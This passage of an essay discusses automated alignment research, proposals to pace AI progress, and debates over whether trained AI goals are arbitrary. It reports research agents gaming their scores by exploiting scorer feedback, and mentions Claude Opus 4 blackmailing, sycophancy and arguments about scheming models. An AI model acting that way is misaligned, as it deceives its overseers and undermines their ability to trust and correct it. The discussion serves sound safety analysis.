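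gap closed = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ideal score − teacher's score)

If the teacher got 60 percent of answers right and an ideally trained student got 80 percent, a method that brought the student to 70 percent would close half the gap.

The student's task was to judge which of two chat replies people would prefer. The two people had spent seven days tuning four existing methods. The nine agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum. They took five days, but together they worked several times as many hours as two people could in a week. The whole effort cost about $18,000.

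The agents' best method also worked on tasks they hadn't practised on. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that this method closed 94 percent of the gap in mathematics and 47 percent in coding. Their second-best method closed 75 percent in mathematics but made the student worse at coding. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, it improved performance by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. They tested only one idea at that scale, in a fairly simple way, so the result may not indicate what agents could achieve with more attempts, but it does show that success on a small model isn't enough to rely on.

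The agents also repeatedly found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. In mathematics, one agent found that the most common answer to a question was usually right and told the student to choose it, ignoring the teacher. Others used the scoring system's feedback to work out some of the hidden answers. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks. They detected and disqualified them, but when they tried to block the tricks, the agents found new ones.

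The researchers could catch the agents' tricks because people still understood the agents' methods and could check an idea in much less time than it would have taken to invent it. They expect this advantage to shrink if training rewards agents only for results, so they suggest also training agents to make their work easy to follow. Anthropic warns that otherwise the outcome could be an "alien science" that people can't verify.

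Most safety research also lacks a score like the one in this experiment. Bowkis and colleagues expect automated research to contain systematic errors that nobody notices. Training tends to remove the mistakes that reviewers catch and leave the ones they miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would, or use arguments that people can't assess. Agents with the same weights may all make the same mistake, so having one check another's work may add little.

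In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith distinguishes two ways to judge alignment research done by AIs. People can examine the result, perhaps with help from other AIs, or they can ask whether the process that produced it is trustworthy. He doubts that AI assistance would let ordinary crowdworkers assess new research in string theory, and people may one day be in that position with AI research. Conceptual work is especially hard to judge because often the only test is for people to think about it. But Carlsmith is hopeful that automated experiments can help. Experiments are easier to judge, and agents could run huge numbers of them to improve the methods people use to judge everything else, including ways to detect scheming models.

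### Approval without understanding

Conitzer doubts that people would overrule a far more capable AI, and this doubt applies even if they stay formally in charge. A self-improvement process might need their approval at each step, but if the AI argued that continuing was safe, they might not feel able to stop it, even after they no longer understood it.

He thinks that fully automating alignment research is close to a contradiction in terms. If people build an AI to do all the remaining research, building it is the last alignment work they do, and nobody is left to correct their mistakes. He calls relying on such a system a "Hail Mary", though he considers it better than starting a takeoff with no safety research. He adds that the people keenest on automated alignment don't seem to feel ready for recursive self-improvement today.

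The gradual plan answers part of this objection, because people would check each generation before giving it more responsibility. But it still ends with a handover, and people could lose the ability to judge the work some time before they notice. A company could test for this by adding proposals with known flaws to the approval process and counting how many the reviewers reject. A falling rejection rate would be a warning, though the test can include only flaws that somebody already understands.

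All these forms of oversight also take time. A three-month training run has room for about thirty consecutive three-day audits. If a new generation appeared every day, a single audit would finish two generations too late.

### What a speed limit would measure

Pachocki proposes matching the pace of AI to the quality of human oversight. Developers would agree on common limits for their models and promise not to cross one until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought.

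A limit needs a measure that is comparable across companies. Pachocki would base it partly on how well a model, before any later training, predicts text it hasn't seen. If the model gives the correct next piece of text a probability *p*, its loss on that piece is −ln *p*. Averaging this over a large body of text gives its pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity. A loss of 0.69 means that the model is about as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing between two equally likely options. Pachocki expects models to gain further "transformative capabilities" as the loss reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.7, though he doesn't know which ones.

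This measure has advantages. Lower loss has come with better reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity skills. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that the measure has held up well while many benchmarks have become obsolete. It also works whether people or AI did the research behind a model.

Average losses are hard to compare across companies because companies cut text into pieces of different sizes. Suppose two models predict a paragraph equally well, each with a total loss of 70. If one company divides the paragraph into 70 pieces and the other into 100, the average losses are 1.0 and 0.7. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more pieces per word than OpenAI, which makes its models look closer to any fixed limit than they are. Dividing total loss by the number of characters in a shared text would remove most of this discrepancy.

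A more serious problem is that the limit would cover only pretraining, the first stage of training. In the second stage, reinforcement learning rewards a model for doing tasks well. Lorica compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded to Pachocki in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing the company's loss curve. He welcomes shared measures but warns that using loss as a limit has drawbacks, including an incentive for companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which brings its own alignment problems.

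Companies could also game a limit on loss. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. It assigns Z a probability of zero, so its loss becomes infinite the first time a Z appears in the test, and the model looks weak. Auditors would spot that trick, but they might miss subtler ones unless they could read the training code and data. They might also have to train the model briefly themselves to reveal abilities the company had disguised.

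Even an honest company could build up unused progress while the limit was in force. If its training methods became twice as efficient every four months, they would be eight times as efficient after a year, and the company could apply the whole improvement to a single model when the limit ended. Slow generations offer the least protection when one generation changes so much.

Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal, since a delay backfires only if the harm from the later burst outweighs the benefit of the extra time, and people could lift the limit gradually. They would prefer to restrict research into better training methods as well. They also think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough to become superhuman AI researchers through further training, in which case a limit on loss alone wouldn't restrain AI capabilities for long.

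In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) suggest limiting the share of computing power that a company spends on making AI more capable. In their illustration, this share falls from 66 to 20 percent. Companies would log every job their chips run, label its purpose and publish the totals. Dean and Larsen admit that the basic version couldn't reliably verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to mislabel their work. They think extra auditing could keep the error around 6 percent. Some work would be hard to label even in good faith. Anthropic's April experiment, for example, was safety research, but a better way to train a strong model from weak supervision could also make models more capable.

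### Seeing inside the companies

All these limits require outsiders to know what a company is doing. Chan and colleagues, including Pachocki and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, urge governments to place auditors inside the leading companies. Companies would have to report how fast their AI is improving, how much of the research it does, and whether it helps make high-stakes research decisions. They also recommend a limit on how fast capabilities advance, safety requirements for continued development, isolated computer networks for AI research, and a way to shut down dangerous experiments.

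Some of these measures have support at the top of the AI industry. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the principles Amodei has proposed for legislation, which include evaluators with the same sort of access as employees and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

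Giving outside assessors access doesn't guarantee that the public learns much. Anthropic said it redacted evidence from METR's assessment to avoid speeding up other developers. Openness conflicts with that aim, since a full account of why research is accelerating might help a rival accelerate too. It could be easier to give the evidence to auditors or a government agency than to publish it. Even then, the evidence may not settle the question, because much of what METR saw had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure what to make of it.

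### Stopping together

A company that agrees that a takeoff would be dangerous may still start one if it expects a rival to do so anyway. Conitzer models the choice as a game between two players. Each gains 1 from its own self-improvement programme, and each programme does an expected damage of *r* to both players. If the risks add up, the first player's payoffs are:

| | The other goes ahead | The other holds back |
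|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | 1 − 2*r* | 1 − *r* |
| Hold back | −*r* | 0 |

Going ahead changes a player's payoff by 1 − *r*, whatever the other player does. If *r* is below 1, each player therefore goes ahead. If *r* is between ½ and 1, both end up worse off than if neither had gone ahead, which makes this a Prisoner's Dilemma. If *r* is above 1, even a selfish player loses by going ahead.

But a second programme might add no danger, if either every such programme would end in catastrophe or none would. The payoff when both go ahead is then 1 − *r*. If *r* is 1.5, each player should do what it expects the other to do. Holding back when the other holds back gives a payoff of 0 instead of −0.5, and going ahead when the other goes ahead gives −0.5 instead of −1.5.

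Conitzer compares this to two neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. If one is going to light candles anyway, the other may as well enjoy some too, but it would be absurd for both to do so when they could agree not to. He suggests they might get into this position out of habit, because they had always lit candles too small to start a fire.

The two games need different kinds of agreement. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each side would gain by secretly breaking a promise to hold back, so an agreement needs inspections and penalties. In the candle game, neither side wants to break the agreement as long as it trusts the other to keep it, so it might be enough for each side to see what the other is doing. But in both games, a company that believes *r* is only a quarter will go ahead regardless, and opaque systems make it hard to prove that company wrong.

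An agreement also has to define what the parties are giving up. AI already speeds up the development of its successors, so recursive self-improvement has no obvious starting point. Jackson, in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks how to distinguish recursive self-improvement from routine AI development and which arrangements need stronger safeguards. Conitzer notes that people could create a sharp boundary by agreeing on a red line, even if there isn't one in the technology itself.

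Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. A meaningful pause would need well-resourced companies in several countries to stop under the same conditions. It would also need rules on what triggers it, what ends it and who decides. Verification would be harder than for nuclear weapons, because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo and ordinary businesses use the same kinds of chips. A developer that continued in secret could take the lead. The inspections and trust needed for earlier arms control agreements took decades to build.

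Some campaigners don't want to wait for such a system. When heads of state jointly called for control of frontier AI in September 2026, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, responded with *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self-improvement* (Brakel, 2026). Anthropic acknowledges that a single company could stop immediately without a treaty, but thinks this would mainly change which company was in front.

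## Whether opacity makes the outcome arbitrary

If people lose control of a takeoff, the outcome depends on the goals of the resulting AI systems. The fourth premise of the pessimistic argument is that those goals will be arbitrary relative to what people want, because an opaque process produced them.

### Three meanings of "arbitrary"

People may call an outcome arbitrary because it varies between runs, because it is unrelated to what its makers intended, or because nobody could have foreseen it. Any one of these can be true without the others.

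A roulette ball lands on different numbers from spin to spin, but the wheel still does what the casino wants. With 37 pockets, it lets the casino count on keeping about 2.7 percent of the money bet in the long run. A vending machine with crossed wires might serve soup every time somebody presses the button for tea. Anyone who has used it once can predict this, but nobody intended it. A program that calculates a previously unknown digit of π gives the same answer on every run, and it is the answer the programmer asked for, but no one knows beforehand what it will be.

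The outcome of AI training varies if the same procedure produces different goals from different random starting weights. The developers' intentions made no difference to the goals if the system would have been just as likely to end up with them had the developers wanted something else and changed the training data and rewards to match. Whether people can foresee the goals depends, as opacity does, on who is trying and how much time they have.

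The pessimist's argument depends mainly on the claim about intentions. Variation between runs would do little harm if every run produced a system people could live with, and surprises would do little harm if they were all pleasant.

### From training to strange goals

Yudkowsky and Soares defend the premise in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *IABIED Book Review* (2026) quotes the book's thesis that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, everyone on Earth will die. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) quotes their claim that a mature AI's preferences are "practically impossible to predict, and vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own".

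Their argument begins with the fact that developers select for behaviour and don't write the goals behind it. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* (2025), part of the book's online supplement, they compare the result to a squirrel's hoarding. A squirrel could in principle store nuts because it understood winter and planned to survive and mate, but that would take a sophisticated brain. A blind urge to hoard was much easier for evolution to produce. Training similarly keeps whatever most easily improves the score. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is why some chatbots flatter people even when a user is losing touch with reality. Training rewarded flattery, and the models seem to have acquired an urge to flatter rather than a wish to help.

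The next step in the argument is that many motives fit the same behaviour. Another part of the supplement (2025) describes an imaginary AI that has learned to paint a barn red. It might like moving its arm smoothly, getting approving looks or seeing bright colours, and it most likely has a mixture of many such preferences. Nobody can tell these motives apart while the AI is painting the barn.

Finally, motives that agree during training can come apart when an AI becomes more capable. People evolved a taste for sweetness when it was a good guide to nutrition, and then learned to make sweets. A simple model shows how this works. Suppose that a food's sweetness, *S*, is the sum of its nutritional value, *N*, and everything else that affects sweetness, *E*. If *N* and *E* are independent, follow bell curves centred on zero and have spreads of 1 and σ, then:

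expected *N* = *S* / (1 + σ²)

If σ is 1/3, as it might be when the sweetest food is ripe fruit, 90 percent of any extra sweetness reflects extra nutrition. If manufacturers learn to make food sweet in other ways and σ rises to 3, only 10 percent does. People's taste for sweetness hasn't changed, but they have new options, and a much more capable AI would have many new options too.

In this model, sweeter food is still slightly more nutritious, so sweetness has become a poor guide but not a harmful one. It becomes harmful if people give up something they need for it, for example by eating sweets instead of meals. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would similarly pursue ends that seem pointless to people, with human extinction as a side effect. For that to happen, the AI's goals must differ from human ones, and it must also be powerful enough to take what people need and care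 too little about them to refrain.

In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares concede that today's models are helpful to most users most of the time. They look for evidence in unusual cases, such as Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail and ChatGPT becoming extremely sycophantic after an update.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, the founders of the AI company Mechanize, have an obvious interest in rejecting the book's conclusion, but they make a good point that the behaviors in these examples, blackmail and flattery, are human vices. If a model learned them from human writing, they are unintended, but they are related to its training and somebody might have predicted them. This makes the outcome less arbitrary, but it doesn't make it safe.

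Barnett and colleagues also object that many motives fit almost any behaviour. A colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office could be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe this without specific evidence. A long list of possible motives is indeed not evidence for any of the sinister ones. But people trust their colleagues partly because they have known many other people. People have only a few years' experience with capable AI, and none with an AI that could gain much by betraying them.

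### What evolution shows

The book's main comparison is with human evolution. Natural selection in effect "trained" people to pass on their genes, but it produced people who use contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares note that few men rushed to donate when sperm banks gave them the chance to have hundreds of children. They also ran an online poll that asked people whether they would accept a million children, each carrying one of their chromosomes, for a dollar. This is genetically equivalent to having about 21,700 children, but 49 percent of more than 1,500 respondents refused. Yudkowsky and Soares advise against taking the poll too seriously, since the hypothetical offer came from "a shady superbeing".

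Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that the comparison is inaccurate. Evolution changes genes, whereas a brain does most of its learning within one lifetime. Pope calculates that a brain updating twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, after which evolution makes one small change. Ancestral and modern humans are therefore products of separate training runs. Someone who grew up with ice cream learned to like it by eating it, so their tastes don't show how an already trained system behaves in a new environment.

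This is a good objection to using evolution to predict how a single trained model will behave. It is weaker for a takeoff, where each successor may also come from a new training run on different data. But whoever trains the successor can still directly reward the behaviour they want, which genes cannot do.

Barnett and colleagues think a child's upbringing is a closer parallel to AI training, because learning changes the connections in a brain directly, much as gradient descent changes weights. In their example, everyone in a culture considers it immoral to lend money at interest. A child who grows up there will very probably agree, so in this case we can predict the result from the training.

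Yudkowsky and Soares accept that evolution and gradient descent are very different, but in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* (2025) they draw the opposite lesson. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, too little for a complete guide to lying, so it was simpler for evolution to make some people genuinely honest and friendly. GPT-3's weights take up about 350 gigabytes, over 400 times as much, which leaves room for far more special cases. Training could therefore teach a large network to appear honest in a huge variety of situations without making it care about honesty.

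Both sides may be right, because gradient descent can fit a network closely to the behaviour that training covers without doing much to determine how it behaves elsewhere. Barnett and colleagues emphasise the close fit, while Yudkowsky and Soares emphasise the situations that training leaves out.

Paul Christiano has suggested that animal breeding is a better comparison for AI training than natural selection, because people can shape the training deliberately. He thinks that humans who were bred to be friendly and willing to accept correction would probably turn out that way, at least within the present range of human ability. But breeders can be careful only about traits they think to check. Those who bred pugs for flat faces, for example, also produced dogs that struggle to breathe.

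Pope concludes that AI forecasters should not cite evolution at all. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that a historical development can still be useful evidence even if we can explain it, since the same standard would exclude most historical comparisons. Evolution shows that selecting for a result can produce a capable mind that doesn't much care about the result, but we can't infer how often this happens from a single case with an unusual mechanism.

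Evolution does not show that goals arise at random, either. Almost everyone likes food and company, and these desires are clearly related to survival and reproduction, even though they differ from a desire to spread one's genes. Yudkowsky and Soares are almost certain that evolution would produce different results if it started again from roughly the level of jellyfish. They may be right, but nobody can test this by rerunning evolution.

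### Counting possible goals

If many goals fit the same training, one way to predict which kind an AI will learn is to count them. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which people should expect an X if a space contains many more Xs than Ys and there is no strong reason to expect a Y. On this view, training will probably miss the goals that are compatible with human survival because they are a tiny fraction of the possible goals.

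*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines a version of the argument that concerns schemers, which are AIs that perform well in training in order to gain power later. Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins. A model that isn't scheming will do well only if it has a fairly specific goal, such as getting gold coins, something that nearly always comes with them, or the reward itself. A schemer could want almost anything, including as many paperclips as possible over all of time, because any such goal might give it a reason to behave well now and gain power later. Far more goals therefore lead to good performance through scheming than without it, and the argument's conclusion is that training will probably produce a schemer.

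Carlsmith doubts this conclusion. Almost every arrangement of car parts fails to be a car, but people still build cars. He imagines that, among the goals that do well in training, 2¹⁰⁰ lead to scheming for each one that doesn't. If each step of training can halve the number of remaining goals, 100 steps are enough to offset that ratio, and a large training run might have more than a million steps. Something in training would still have to favor a model that doesn't scheme.

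It is also unclear what to count. A man whose town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one may still choose a Mexican one because he prefers the food, so the number of restaurants may not predict where he eats. Training might likewise favour one class of models over another, however many goals each class contains.

Carlsmith therefore relies on what he calls a "hazy" counting argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a good reason to rule it out. Partly for this reason, he put the chance of scheming at about 25 percent for a model that is trained with the usual methods, pursues goals, understands its own situation, and is somewhat more capable than humans.

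Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn arithmetic. They describe a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of ways to answer every problem while getting those examples right is:

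19,999^(100,000,000 − 992)

Almost all of these ways are useless. One picked at random would correctly answer about one in 20,000 new problems. Yet real networks learn to add, and larger networks usually do better, although they can represent even more of the useless patterns.

Networks can also learn badly. Belrose and Pope cite experiments by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who rewarded networks for failing on new examples. These networks were nearly perfect on their training data and no better than chance on other data. Ordinary training avoided such networks, even though their weights were often close to those it produced, so it doesn't choose evenly from everything that fits the data. Belrose and Pope conclude that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1 percent or less.

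Some commenters on their essay thought they had refuted only a crude version of the argument. Byrnes argued that people should count settings of the weights, not patterns of behaviour. Suppose a network's weights take up *B* bits and a behaviour fixes *k* of them. The other bits can have any value, so the number of settings that produce the behaviour is:

2^(*B* − *k*)

A behaviour that needs ten fewer bits to specify is about a thousand times as common. Belrose and Pope calculate that a table of arbitrary answers to every addition problem would need about 179 megabytes, whereas a rule for addition is short. This way of counting correctly predicts that networks can learn to add.

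The disagreement then depends on which goals are simple. Byrnes argues that "pursue some goal or other", with the details left to chance, takes fewer bits to specify than "be helpful". But a schemer also has to work out when to pretend and keep track of its story, which takes extra computation. Carlsmith guesses that this disadvantage substantially outweighs any gain from a simpler goal. Byrnes thinks it may be negligible in a powerful AI, which would already be good at planning.

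Belrose and Pope also doubt that AIs will have separate goals that can be counted. They regard a goal as a summary of behaviour. When a frog snaps at a fly, they think there may be no further fact about whether it wants flies or small black dots. But as they acknowledge, this doesn't settle what an AI will do in situations unlike its training. A frog in a room full of black beads will still either snap at them or not, however we describe its goal.

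An experiment by Lauro Langosco and colleagues is an example of such a case. They trained an AI to play a video game in which it had to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The AI learned to go right, and when the researchers moved the coin, the AI often ran past it. Placing the coin at random in just a couple of percent of the training levels fixed the problem.

The AI's goal was unintended, but it was a simple rule that somebody might have guessed from the data, not a random draw from the enormous number of strategies that fitted the original levels. A small change to the data corrected it. The counting argument is therefore poor evidence that training produces random goals. It is still a good reason to worry about data that fit more than one simple goal. The researchers could fix the coin problem because they knew the alternatives were "go right" and "get the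 coin", but developers may not think of the alternatives to "be helpful" that matter in a takeoff.

### How alike trained models are

Comparing trained models gives more direct evidence about variation. In 2019 Tom McCoy and colleagues trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started with the same general language training and differed only in a few random starting weights and the order of the new examples. All scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent on a standard test. But their scores ranged from 0 to 66 percent on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the second sentence doesn't follow from the first.

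The standard test did not reveal these differences, so testing one model may be a poor way to learn about another. But BERT was small by today's standards, and the differences concerned grammar rather than goals. Better models might also vary less, because there are fewer correct solutions to learn than incorrect ones.

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a broader claim along these lines, the Platonic representation hypothesis. It holds that as networks improve, their internal representations converge because they all model the same world. To test this, the researchers gave pictures to vision models and the matching captions to language models. For each item, they checked whether the two models treated the same other items as most similar to it. Better language models agreed more closely with vision models, but the agreement reached only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the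 researchers left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

Even if models converged completely in what they know, Soares's distinction between knowing what people want and caring about it would still apply.

Other researchers have studied models' preferences directly. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes and fitted a statistical model to the answers. It gives each outcome an average value μ and a spread σ. The probability that a model prefers outcome A to outcome B is then:

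P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Here Φ converts a difference in value into a probability, which is one half if the averages are equal. If a model's choices went in circles, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of values would fit them well. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) reports that the study by Mazeika and colleagues covered 500 outcomes and 23 models, and that the fit improved as models got larger. Mazeika and colleagues also found that more capable models had more similar preferences, which they called utility convergence.

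This is evidence against the idea that each training run produces its own random goals. But developers would not have chosen some of the shared preferences. Trhlik and colleagues cite a preference for the models' own well-being over that of humans as one of the notable findings.

*Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) found another shared pattern using everyday dilemmas from four Reddit advice forums. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini-2.5-Flash, which come from three companies in two countries, all favoured exploration and growth most often, and benevolence and connection least often. Encouraging someone to take a job abroad, away from their family, isn't necessarily unkind. Still, it seems unlikely that all three companies set out to rank benevolence last.

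Models can therefore converge on preferences that nobody wanted. Convergence would make the outcome less random and easier to foresee, but it could also make the danger worse. If every leading model had the same flaw, a company that used a rival's model to check its own might miss it.

Preferences are also less stable than these results suggest. Trhlik and colleagues collected over 1.2 million choices from five models, made either with no stated task or while writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script. Each model's broad ordering of 50 outcomes mostly held across tasks, but the rates at which it traded one outcome for another changed by a factor of 2.47 at the median. If a model treated one life in one region as worth two in another with no stated task, a change of that size could make that life worth nearly five.

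Other experiments support the same conclusion. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu and Wang, 2025) found that a minor change in a prompt's format could often reverse a model's choice. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (Nair and Wang, 2025) compared the values that five small models expressed in short and long answers and found only a weak correlation.

But some of this variation follows a pattern. When Trhlik and colleagues asked models to compare countries, all five leaned more towards poorer countries when writing a video script and more towards richer ones when given no stated task. Testing models without a task therefore skews the results in a consistent direction. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the five, was also the most sensitive to the task, so more capable models may not have fixed preferences in every respect.

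These models may resemble one another mainly because they all learned from similar collections of human writing. That is reassuring about systems that people train in the same way, because it ties their preferences to something people know well. But later in a takeoff, AI might write most of the training data and do most of the judging. Preferences could then drift from their human starting point in ways that today's comparisons can't predict.

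### What reading the goals would change

Training determines an AI's goals, whether or not anyone can read them afterwards. Making a system readable does not by itself give it good goals. A program whose code includes the line "make as many paperclips as possible" is clear and could still be dangerous. Nobody can read human brains, yet people have friends with decent goals.

Reading the goals would help people choose between models and decide what to change. Suppose a company trains ten models, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of having good goals. The chance that at least one does is 65 percent:

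1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

Variation between runs would help only a company that could read the models' goals, since it would pick a good model whenever it had one. A company that couldn't tell the models apart would still have only a 10 percent chance of picking well.

If training always led to the same goals, the company would have no better model to pick. But reading the goals once would show it whether to change the training. Either way, the company would have to act on what it found, and it might not do so if it were in a race.

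Even perfect transparency would leave some consequences hard to foresee. Someone who could read the brain of an early human might have found a strong liking for sweetness. They would still have needed to foresee farming and factories to predict ice cream, and modern chemistry to predict sweeteners with almost no calories. Similarly, developers might read an AI's goals correctly and still fail to predict what it would do once it had invented new ways to satisfy them.
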